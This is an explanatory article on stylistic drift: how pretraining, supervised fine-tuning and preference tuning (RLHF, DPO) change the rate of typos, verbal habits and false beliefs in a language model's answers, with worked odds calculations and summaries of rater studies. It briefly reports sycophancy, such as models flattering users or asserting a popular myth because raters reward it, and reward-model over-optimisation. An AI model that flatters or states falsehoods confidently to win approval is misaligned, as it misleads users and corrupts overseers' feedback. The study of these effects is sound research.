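# Stylistic drift and the imitation of human error in preference-tuned language models

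## Training stages and kinds of human imperfection

Stylistic drift is a change in how a language model writes that arises during training and that its developers did not intend. A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from enormous collections of writing, much of it by people. People misspell words, overuse pet phrases and repeat false claims, so a model that predicts their writing well must also predict these flaws. Developers then use preference tuning, which trains the model further on judgements of which answers are better. How this affects the flaws is far from obvious.

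To help keep the stages apart, suppose someone asks a model whether a person on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China. The correct answer is no, though many people believe otherwise. The model can produce two answers. Answer A is "No. Its far too narrow to see from that distance." Answer B is "Great question! Yes, the Wall is the only human-made structure visible from the Moon." A is true but lacks an apostrophe. B has no spelling errors, but it opens with a stock compliment and is false.

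### From web text to a tuned model

Training begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is a base model, which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes as "a document generator". Given the question about the Wall, it may continue with an answer or with more quiz questions, since web pages contain both.

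Nothing in this procedure refers to correctness. Suppose a third of writers typed "Its" where a sentence like A's needed "It's". A perfect predictor gives the wrong form a probability of one third, and if it generates text by drawing tokens according to their probabilities, it makes the mistake a third of the time. The same applies to false beliefs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers may want a model to be aware of it, but certainly not to assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, a coding assistant has to recognise common programming mistakes in order to fix them, but its own code should resemble the work of the good programmers in its data, who may be rare.

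The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models write example answers, and the model trains on them with the same next-token rule. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts (the texts that users submit) for this stage. After SFT, the model answers the question about the Wall and stops adding quiz questions. But it is still learning by imitation, now from a small and careful group instead of the crowd. If the contractors write "Its" for "It's" one time in fifty, training pushes the model towards making that error at the same rate.

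For preference tuning, the SFT model answers the same question twice. The two answers differ because the model samples tokens at random. A rater reads both and marks one as better. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by asking contractors to rank four to nine answers at once, which gives up to 36 pairs per question.

A rater who knows about the Wall picks A despite the apostrophe error. A rater who shares the misconception probably picks B, which is friendlier and tidier. Either way, the rater judges the whole answer, and the choice alone does not record why. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than its rival, and both may be wrong. Besides ranking answers, InstructGPT's contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and filled in yes-or-no fields for problems such as invented facts, violent content and failure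 to follow the instruction. The form had no field for spelling or stale phrasing.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these verdicts to train a second network, the reward model. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a score. The gap between two scores stands for the odds that a rater would choose one answer over the other:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

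If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the rater chooses A is about 73%, and at two points it is 88%. These predictions are often wrong, partly because raters disagree. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose ratings were not in the training data.

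Then, over many rounds, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also applies a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, and because the language model might otherwise produce only a few high-scoring answers. So if "Great question!" adds a little to the score, the phrase can spread to answers that no rater saw, until the penalty outweighs the gain.

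SFT and reinforcement learning together took under 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's original training, according to figures Türkoğlu collects from the InstructGPT work. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model and the rounds of trial and scoring. For each pair, the program calculates how much more probable answer A is under the model than under the reference model, does the same for B, and adjusts the model to widen the difference in A's favour. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have more influence on the adjustment. Training on A pushes up the probability of all its tokens, including the faulty "Its".

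A single preference pair therefore does little to determine which habits a model learns. If wrong apostrophes appear equally often in chosen and rejected answers, and for reasons unrelated to the choice, their effects on training should roughly cancel over thousands of pairs, but even a slight imbalance adds up. The same is true of compliments, bullet points and myths about the Moon.

### Who does the judging

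The raters described so far are people, but in many training runs developers now prompt another language model to compare or score the answers. Lambert reports in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that feedback from models eventually became the default because a human judgement costs between one dollar and more than ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human preference pair at about $1.30 and a synthetic pair at one to two cents, including writing the conversation.

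At every budget where they tried both sources, the synthetic pairs produced models at least as good as the human pairs did, as judged by another model. Two of the authors compared that model's judgments with their own on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the model 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the model somewhat more often. These results are decent support for using the model in place of human judges, though the sample is very small.

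The *LLM-jp-4* models are an example of such a pipeline. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that scored several candidate answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. For most of the data, the judge's instructions listed usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The correctness criterion should lower B's score for its claim about the Moon, but the judge model decides whether to penalize A for a missing apostrophe.

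A small amount of preference tuning can change how a model writes, even when no person supplies the preferences. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports a DPO run that took under five minutes and used 89 pairs, all labeled by a judge model. A measure of repetition fell from 0.114 to zero, and a score for how much the text sounded like speech rose from 2.06 to 3.67. The model was tiny and the test had only 24 comparisons, so the size of the effect means little for large systems.

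*Who's in Charge?* (2026) says that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in training, alongside synthetic data. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help to improve its models, and that several lost the work for using AI to do it. So some supposedly human data may also come from models. Developers disclose little about this. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, had "substantial post-training" to match the values in its constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave. Lambert notes that the balance between human and model judgements in the newest systems is unknown.

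When people judge the outputs, preference tuning passes on human tastes and blind spots. When a model judges them, tuning passes on whatever that model tends to score highly, which need not be the same. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while model judgements are consistent but more biased. Noise tends to average out over many pairs, but bias does not. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) addresses the same concern and proposes a correction to DPO for systematic differences between model judges and people. Lambert also cites evidence that models favour their own text when they act as judges. A phrase that a judge model overuses could then become more common in the next model without any person having liked it.

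Public collections of preference pairs mix these sources. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined five such collections. GPT-4 scored the answers in one of them, UltraFeedback, and more than a thousand people scored those in another, HelpSteer. In four of the five, a separate reward model contradicted the recorded order in 20 to 30% of pairs. This doesn't establish which judgment was wrong, but it does mean that which answer is better is less certain than the training procedure assumes.

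### Three kinds of imperfection

The missing apostrophe in A is a surface error, a term that covers typos, misspellings, and slips of grammar or punctuation. A careful reader can spot it in a single answer without knowing anything about the Moon, and checking software can often catch it too. A hurried rater may miss it or not care about it.

A verbal habit is a word, construction or punctuation mark that a model uses far more often than people do. "Great question!" may be one. The phrase is a fault only when it is repeated too often, so a rater who compares two answers at a time can't easily notice the problem. The people likely to notice are those who see hundreds of answers, such as regular users, teachers with a pile of essays, and researchers who count words.

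Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* includes an example from Tülu 3, an open family of models. When asked what RLHF is, the version trained with SFT alone gives four plain paragraphs. The version also trained with DPO gives much the same information at greater length, with numbered points and bold headings. Lambert calls this group of habits, which includes emojis and bullet points, "chattiness", though any one of these lists is defensible on its own.

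A language model's verbal habits fit awkwardly among human imperfections, since by definition people do not have them to the same degree. One person's odd style is almost the reverse case. If someone writes only in lower case and never uses commas, a base model given the first page of that person's diary should continue in the same style, but an assistant given a plain question has no such text to continue.

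B's claim about the Moon is an error of judgement, meaning a false belief, reasoning bias or wrong answer of a kind that people also produce. Only someone who knows the answer or looks it up will notice the error. Raters are therefore a weak defence against the errors most common among people, because they may believe them too. Lambert observes that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, reflects human weaknesses that developers often do not think to mention in their instructions to raters, whereas wordiness and formatting are easier to detect and correct. Ouyang and colleagues found both kinds of fault in InstructGPT, which sometimes overlooked a false premise in an instruction and sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

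### Three routes to the output

Models acquire human flaws most directly through imitation, by reproducing flaws in the text they train on. This happens mainly in pretraining and to a lesser extent in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Models can also pick up flaws through selection, when raters reward them or overlook them. Training reinforces a compliment when a rater chooses an answer for its warmth, and it can also reinforce an apostrophe error that a rater overlooks in an answer chosen for its accuracy. Selection can also work against flaws. Djuhera and colleagues describe Code-Preference-Pairs, a collection of over 55,000 pairs of computer programs, whose maker deliberately put bugs into the rejected versions so that training would steer models away from them.

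Sometimes a flaw is there because somebody asked for it. A novelist may want a text message from a hurried teenager, spelling mistakes included, or a developer may train a simulated pupil to get sums wrong. Such deliberate imitation is good evidence that a model can make human mistakes, but it is no evidence that preference tuning pushed the model towards them.

The source of an error is rarely clear from the finished text. A chatbot that writes "Its" for "It's" may have picked up the error from web text, or the error may have become more common because raters let it pass. To tell which, researchers need checkpoints, saved copies of the same model at different points in its training. An error that is as common in the base model as in the tuned model suggests imitation, while an increase between the SFT checkpoint and the tuned model suggests selection.

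### The question and its possible answers

Preference tuning may make models reproduce human imperfections without anyone asking for it, or it may move them away from these imperfections. Isolating its effect requires comparing the tuned model with the same model before tuning. A comparison with people is not enough, because a tuned model may make fewer typos than people do and still make more than it did before tuning.

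Preference tuning may increase the human flaws in a model's writing. If enough raters believe the myth about the Wall, they will prefer B to A, and the model may end up asserting the myth more often than it appeared in the web text. Tuning could just as easily reduce human flaws, since raters may dislike sloppy spelling, and a model that keeps mainly to the most common way of writing something will lose rarer slips even if nobody minds them. It may also produce flaws that people do not have, such as starting every answer with a compliment.

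These outcomes can occur in the same model. It could stop omitting the apostrophe, still repeat the myth about the Wall and start giving the compliment.

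## What the training objectives predict

Each training stage has an objective, a number that the training program raises or lowers. We can use the objective to calculate what a perfectly trained model would write, including how often it would leave out the apostrophe. This calculation gives part of the answer before anyone examines a model.

### Imitation keeps errors at their rate in the data

Next-token training lowers the loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose again that a third of writers put "Its" where "It's" belongs. If the model gives "Its" a probability of one half, the average loss there is 0.69. If it gives "Its" only one tenth, which would be better spelling, the loss rises to 0.84. The loss is lowest, at 0.64, when the probability is exactly one third, so training pushes a model that spells better than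 its data towards the data's error rate.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly argues that the pretraining objective naturally leads to calibration, and with it some false statements. When a model is calibrated, about 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. The paper adds that base models are often calibrated, but that reinforcement learning can make them less so.

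No real model reaches the minimum loss, so its habits can differ from those in the data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. They proved that this chance differs between model and data by at most the square root of the excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum. By the same mathematics, the rate of any single feature differs by at most the square root of half the excess. An excess of 0.0002 therefore keeps a typo's rate within one percentage point of its rate in the data. Over a long answer, the excess adds up token by token, and the guarantee soon becomes useless.

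Models can also miss the human level in either direction. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's survey answers. Before that training, three of the four repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming tasks, the models started both above and below the human level, and more human examples moved them towards it in both cases. So imitation does not inherently tidy up human writing, at least when there is enough data.

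Users may still see fewer errors than the model has learned, depending on the sampling temperature, T. The sampling program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, this changes nothing. At T = 0.5, it squares the probabilities before rescaling, so the faulty "Its" falls from 33% to 20%, and a slip that starts at 10% falls to 1.2%. At T = 0.25, "Its" falls to about 6%.

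Lowering the temperature favours common outputs, which can make a common error more frequent. If the model's next token would begin a popular myth with probability 60%, that probability rises to 69% at T = 0.5. Temperature doesn't change the model's parameters, so comparisons of a model before and after preference tuning have to use the same temperature for both. Otherwise a change of setting can look like an effect of training.

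### The optimum of preference tuning

RLHF has a different objective, the average reward minus β times a penalty for straying from the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(tuned(y)/ref(y)) over the answers y that the tuned model writes, where tuned(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities the two models assign to the whole answer. The smaller β is, the less a given divergence lowers the objective.

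The best possible trade-off has a simple form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, which means that this quantity is the same for every answer:

r(y) − β × ln(tuned(y)/ref(y))

where r(y) is the answer's reward. Solving for the tuned probability gives

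tuned(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The tuned model is thus the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward.

DPO has the same target, but Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β × ln(tuned(y)/ref(y)) + β × ln Z. A rater's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. The two models' probabilities are then enough to predict the choice, and DPO fits that prediction to the recorded choices.

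Any answer that the reference model could write keeps some probability under this formula, because an exponential is always above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this result for such penalties. The reference model's flaws, such as typos, can therefore become very rare at the optimum but cannot disappear entirely.

### From rewards to error rates

Take a flawed answer and its clean twin, identical except for the apostrophe. Dividing one tuned probability by the other cancels Z:

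tuned(flawed)/tuned(clean) = ref(flawed)/ref(clean) × e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the flawed answer's reward minus the clean answer's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to explain why tuned models lose variety. Small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability, while two answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio whatever the value of β.

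The rule carries over from a pair of answers to a feature of answers in general, such as containing a typo. Odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its absence, so a 10% error rate means odds of 1 to 9. If the flaw changes the reward by the same Δ wherever it occurs, and flawed and clean answers are otherwise alike, then

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × e^(Δ/β)

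When the answers that raters compare also differ in other ways, preference tuning can make typos more common even if every rater dislikes them. This can happen if typos occur mainly in short, blunt answers and raters strongly prefer short answers.

The Bradley-Terry model, which predicts choices from score gaps, gives Δ = ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the flawed answer to its clean version. Substituting this into the rule gives a multiplier of (p/(1−p))^(1/β). Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, which raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. For summaries they used β = 0.5, which only squares the odds.

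Suppose a reference model misspells something in 10% of its answers and raters prefer the clean answer 60% of the time. Then p is 0.4 and the raters' odds are two thirds. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is two thirds to the tenth power, or about 0.017, and the error rate falls from 10% to about 0.2%. If raters do not notice the misspelling, p is 0.5, the multiplier is 1, and the rate stays at 10% however long training runs. If they prefer the flawed answer 52% of the time, perhaps because it reads as more natural, the multiplier is about 2.2 and the rate rises to about 20%.

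| Comparisons won by the flawed answer | Error rate after tuning, β = 0.1 | Error rate after tuning, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 20% | 11.5% |

A few careful raters are enough to produce the first row. If one rater in five notices the error and always rejects it, and the other four choose at random, the clean answer wins 60% of the time, which can remove almost all of a model's spelling errors. The last row is more worrying because nobody reading the raters' choices would think 52% was a strong preference. Only experiments with misspelled answers can show which row is realistic.

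With a weaker penalty, even smaller preferences have a large effect. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that setting, a flaw that wins 50.1% of comparisons rises from 10% of answers to 86%.

The same calculation applies to errors of judgement. Suppose the reference model asserts the myth about the Great Wall in 30% of its answers, and answers that assert it win 55% of comparisons against those that don't. At β = 0.1, the tuned model asserts the myth in 76% of its answers.

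Even a perfect reward model does not ensure that the tuned model gives answers in proportion to its raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers that raters favour 51% to 49%. With no penalty, the best strategy is to give the majority's answer every time. With the penalty, the result depends on β and on the reference model. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the tuned model gives the majority's answer 51% of the time for β = 1, 60% for β = 0.1 and 98% for β = 0.01.

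Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety that doesn't use the reference model. In theory, this exactly reproduces the proportions in the raters' preferences. When they applied it directly to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the model stopped producing readable text, and they had to restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. The reference model keeps the tuned model's English fluent, but it also preserves typos that the raters fail to notice.

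### A preference for familiar text

The middle row of the table assumes that raters are indifferent to typos they do not notice, but they may not be. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to find it more believable, without being able to say why. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "typicality bias" for the resulting tilt in preference data, where raters favour the more predictable of two equally good answers.

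They write the reward as

r(y) = true(y) + α × ln ref(y) + noise

where true(y) is the answer's real usefulness, ln ref(y) stands for how typical the text is, and α measures how much raters care about typicality. The noise depends only on the prompt and cancels. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum turns the middle term into another power of ref(y):

tuned(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true(y)/β)

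The sign ∝ means "proportional to". When answers are equally useful, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities, and it works like a low temperature applied to whole answers. With α = β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, so a misspelled answer that was nine times less likely than the same answer spelled correctly becomes 81 times less likely, even though no rater consciously objected to it.

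Under these training objectives, whether a flaw fades or spreads should depend on how common it already is. Rare typos and odd personal styles should fade because they are improbable under the reference model. A stock phrase that was already the most likely opening should spread. So should a myth that is more common than the truth, unless raters mark it down for being false.

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in jokes, stories and other tasks with many good answers. They set erroneous answers aside, reasoning that a well-trained model rarely produces them. They did not test the prediction about typos, although it follows from their formula.

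To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured each answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which answer in each pair got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. At these values, an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates of α were between 0.46 and 0.49.

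In a further check of four preference collections against five smaller base models, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 scored the answers in one of the collections, UltraFeedback, so the preference for more probable answers is not confined to human raters.

The claim that α is positive looks well supported. What α measures is less certain, because pairs that match on correctness can still differ in clarity or completeness. Clear prose may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects good judgement rather than bias.

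The size of the effect on typos is almost unknown, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimate of α is based on the average per token. Suppose a typo makes a 100-token answer a hundred times less likely. Inserting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, and typicality bias then cuts the typo's odds by a factor of about 250 billion. If raters respond to the average instead, the effective exponent is about 1.06 and the odds fall by less than a quarter. The second reading matches what Zhang and colleagues measured. It suggests that raters barely register a single slip in a long answer as untypical, but would register a style that is unusual in every sentence.

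The typicality measurements used a base model, but the penalty in RLHF usually measures divergence from the model after supervised fine-tuning. When the models differ, the two factors don't combine into a single power of one distribution, although both still favour common forms where the models agree.

### When the predictions fail

So far the reward has reflected the raters accurately and training has reached the optimum. Neither is true in practice.

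Even a small error in the reward model can do damage. A 52% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.08, so if the reward model scores misspelled answers 0.08 too high, the error rate doubles at β = 0.1, even though the raters are indifferent. *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land et al., 2024) describes earlier findings of this general kind, in which the reward model's scores kept rising while real performance stalled or got worse. Later work found a similar pattern in DPO.

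The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same parameters to answer all of them. A reward given in one setting can therefore change behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the one personality setting where it had been rewarded. A flaw can become more common in the same way, even on prompts where no rater or reward model favoured it.

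DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, but it doesn't control where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose the two answers each start at 10%. Training could lower the chosen answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls because the ratio between them has improved fiftyfold, yet the model now gives the preferred answer half as often. The combined probability of all other answers, which no rater compared, has risen from 80% to almost 95%.

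*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers falling in Pythia-410M, a small open model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a DPO run with an added term to keep the probability of the chosen answers from falling. An answer's implicit reward is β times the log of the factor by which its probability changed. In this run, the implicit reward of the rejected answers fell to −14.2 while that of the chosen answers stayed within 0.08 of zero, so nearly all the change came from making the rejected answers less likely.

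*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that probability taken from the answers in a preference pair can move to answers outside the pair, especially those that were already likely after supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that answers similar in meaning to the chosen one also become more likely.

Researchers disagree about why the chosen answer can lose probability. Ren and Sutherland proposed a "squeezing effect", in which lowering a rejected answer's probability shifts most of the lost probability to tokens that are already probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) argues that squeezing can't be the whole explanation, because the chosen answer can never lose probability in the simplified model Ren and Sutherland analysed. It attributes the drop to how the network's internal representation of the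 prompt changes during training.

Typos may become rarer under either account. If the freed probability goes mostly to forms that were already common, correct spellings and stock phrases will usually become more likely. A fall in typos after DPO is therefore weak evidence that raters disliked typos.

As a partial remedy, the makers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron added a term to the loss that keeps the chosen answers probable, according to Shi and colleagues. This term is ordinary next-token training on the chosen answers, so it also trains the model to imitate any typos they contain. In Shi and colleagues' own experiments, with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, raising the probability of the chosen answers further did not reliably improve the output and sometimes made it worse.

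Training usually ends before it reaches the optimum. Shi and colleagues, for example, made at most one pass through their data and checked every 50 steps whether to stop. In the simplest case, stopping early leaves the error rate between its old value and the predicted one, so in the example with a 60% preference, typos might fall from 10% to 3% instead of 0.2%. In RLHF, rare flaws may stay furthest from their predicted rates, because the model learns only from answers it happens to write. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early can't fully remove the skew towards majority views, since the target itself is skewed.

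Training can also miss the optimum more severely on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong. For these tasks, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small and the network cannot represent the ideal spread of answers, training will drift towards a handful of right answers, because one answer is easier to learn than the correct proportions of many. The odds rule would then fail, since a typo or pet phrase in one of the surviving answers would appear repeatedly, whatever its original frequency.

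## What human raters and model judges reward

Under the odds rule, how common typos are after preference tuning depends on how often raters choose a misspelled answer over a clean one. An experiment in *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) gives a rough estimate of that rate.

### Spelling, grammar and facts

The experiment used 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question, each kind in a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. One kind was correct. Three contained factual errors (one minor, about three minor, or about three major). For the other two, GPT-4 wrote as an advanced learner of English who makes spelling mistakes or as an intermediate learner who makes grammatical ones. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended errors.

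Then 377 crowd workers in the United States compared the answers in pairs and could declare a tie. Twenty experts, all with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, also acted as judges. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

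| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Misspelled | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Ungrammatical | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

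In the crowd's judgements, correct answers rate 50 points higher than misspelled ones. That gap means a misspelled answer should win about 43% of its comparisons with a correct one, counting a tie as half a win. By the odds rule, tuning at β = 0.1 makes misspelled answers about 18 times rarer relative to correct ones, ungrammatical answers about 79 times rarer, and answers with one minor factual error only about 2.7 times rarer. A model tuned on these judgements would lose most of its misspellings but keep a fair share of its small factual errors.

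Length matters far more than any of this. Correct answers of 50 words score 121 points lower than those of 100 words, which would make the shorter answers about a thousand times rarer. A misspelled answer of 100 words should beat a correctly spelled one of 50 words about 60% of the time.

The figure of 18 probably overstates the effect of an ordinary typo, because Wu and Aji's misspelled answers are full of errors. Their sample answer about stress begins with "Whenevr feeling stressed" and has about eight slips in 48 words, several of them grammatical. At that density, a 100-word answer would have about sixteen. If each slip accounted for an equal share of the 50 points, one slip alone would make an answer only about 1.2 times rarer. The answers also differ in content, since GPT-4 wrote each kind separately, whereas the odds rule assumes that they differ only in their errors. On the other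 hand, dropping the ties would widen all the gaps.

The paper's results only partly support its main claim, that judges rate factually wrong answers above short or ungrammatical ones. The crowd rated answers with every kind of factual error above ungrammatical ones, though answers with several major errors led by only 10 points. Among the factually wrong answers, the experts rated only those with a single minor error above ungrammatical ones, and they rated those with several major errors 216 points below. Each kind of answer appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons, so their gaps of 20 or 30 points could easily be due to chance, but the 216-point gap is less likely to be.

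GPT-4 penalized language errors much more than people did. Its ratings imply that a misspelled answer would beat a correct one only about 18% of the time, and it rated ungrammatical answers lowest among full-length answers, below those with several major factual errors. When Wu and Aji asked about language alone, GPT-4's ratings for correct and ungrammatical answers were 855 points apart, compared with 45 for the crowd's ratings. Preference data scored by GPT-4, such as UltraFeedback, therefore probably discourage surface errors more than data from crowd workers do.

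Newer model judges are not always so strict. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes an automated scoring system, built on a language model, whose scores barely changed until about 35% of the characters in a response were wrong. Its developers consider spelling irrelevant to what it should measure, so its tolerance may reflect their design rather than a general change in models.

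Whether a judge sees answers separately or together can also affect the ratings. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), GPT-4o rated the carefulness of tweets in conventional and unconventional spelling. The average ratings differed by 36 points when the model saw each version alone and by 53 points when it saw both together. Claude and DeepSeek models showed the same pattern. Preference data usually come from side-by-side comparisons, which seem to increase the effect of unusual spelling on ratings, at least with model judges.

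Reward models can also react to typos in ways the raters did not. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that small changes to a reward model's input can reduce its accuracy to below chance, even when the changes preserve the meaning or the correct ranking. The changes include swapped, missing and extra letters at rates typical of real typing, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). However, accuracy at ranking answers doesn't show whether a typo raises or lowers a score, which determines whether typos spread.

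### Confident answers and hidden errors

Wu and Aji inserted errors deliberately, but raters in ordinary preference tuning judge whatever the models write. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied which faults affect the overall scores of such answers. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Most of the texts came from four language models, and the rest were human-written references. A second group checked the same texts for ten types of error. A regression then estimated how much each type lowered the overall score.

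Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Spelling and grammar errors had no estimated effect, but only about 1% of the texts contained any, too few to show whether raters mind them. These errors were about as rare in the human-written references as in the models' answers. So by 2023, raters comparing typical answers saw few typos, and when neither answer in a pair has a typo, the rater's choice gives no direct information about typos.

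False claims were far more common than the crowd noticed. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and then checked a subset of the answers for errors themselves:

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowd | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
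| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only 300 answers for each type of error, spread over five kinds of instruction, so the differences in their figures are uncertain. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for the small sample to explain.

Raters also gave assertive answers higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone does not establish a bias. Combined with the missed errors, it suggests how preference tuning could favour errors of judgement. Raters are more likely to miss a myth stated flatly, like answer B's claim about the Great Wall, than the same myth with a hedge. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's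 Command model at the same level of quality, but the two models differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence about RLHF.

People's stated priorities are an incomplete guide to which answers they rate highly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people first stated their priorities and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Participants rated the importance of fluency at 87 out of 100 on average, and factuality at 89. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, tracked the answers' ratings at least as closely as automatic measures of fluency, factuality and the other qualities in the survey.

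Those automatic measures are crude and may have missed qualities that people responded to. People who gave a quality high priority did favour models that other participants saw as strong in it. The results therefore don't show that raters are indifferent to fluency, but a developer can't assume that raters who say they want well-written answers will consistently choose them over longer or better-formatted ones.

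### Favourite words and phrases

Verbal habits are harder to test in this way, because the word "nuanced" is not a flaw in a single answer. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first looked for words that become more common during tuning, then tested whether people prefer text that contains them.

Juzek and Ward first took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before AI writing was common. They gave the first half of each to two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2: the base model and the "Instruct" version, which Meta had tuned with SFT and DPO. Each version wrote over two million words of continuations, and Juzek and Ward compared how often each word appeared in the two sets.

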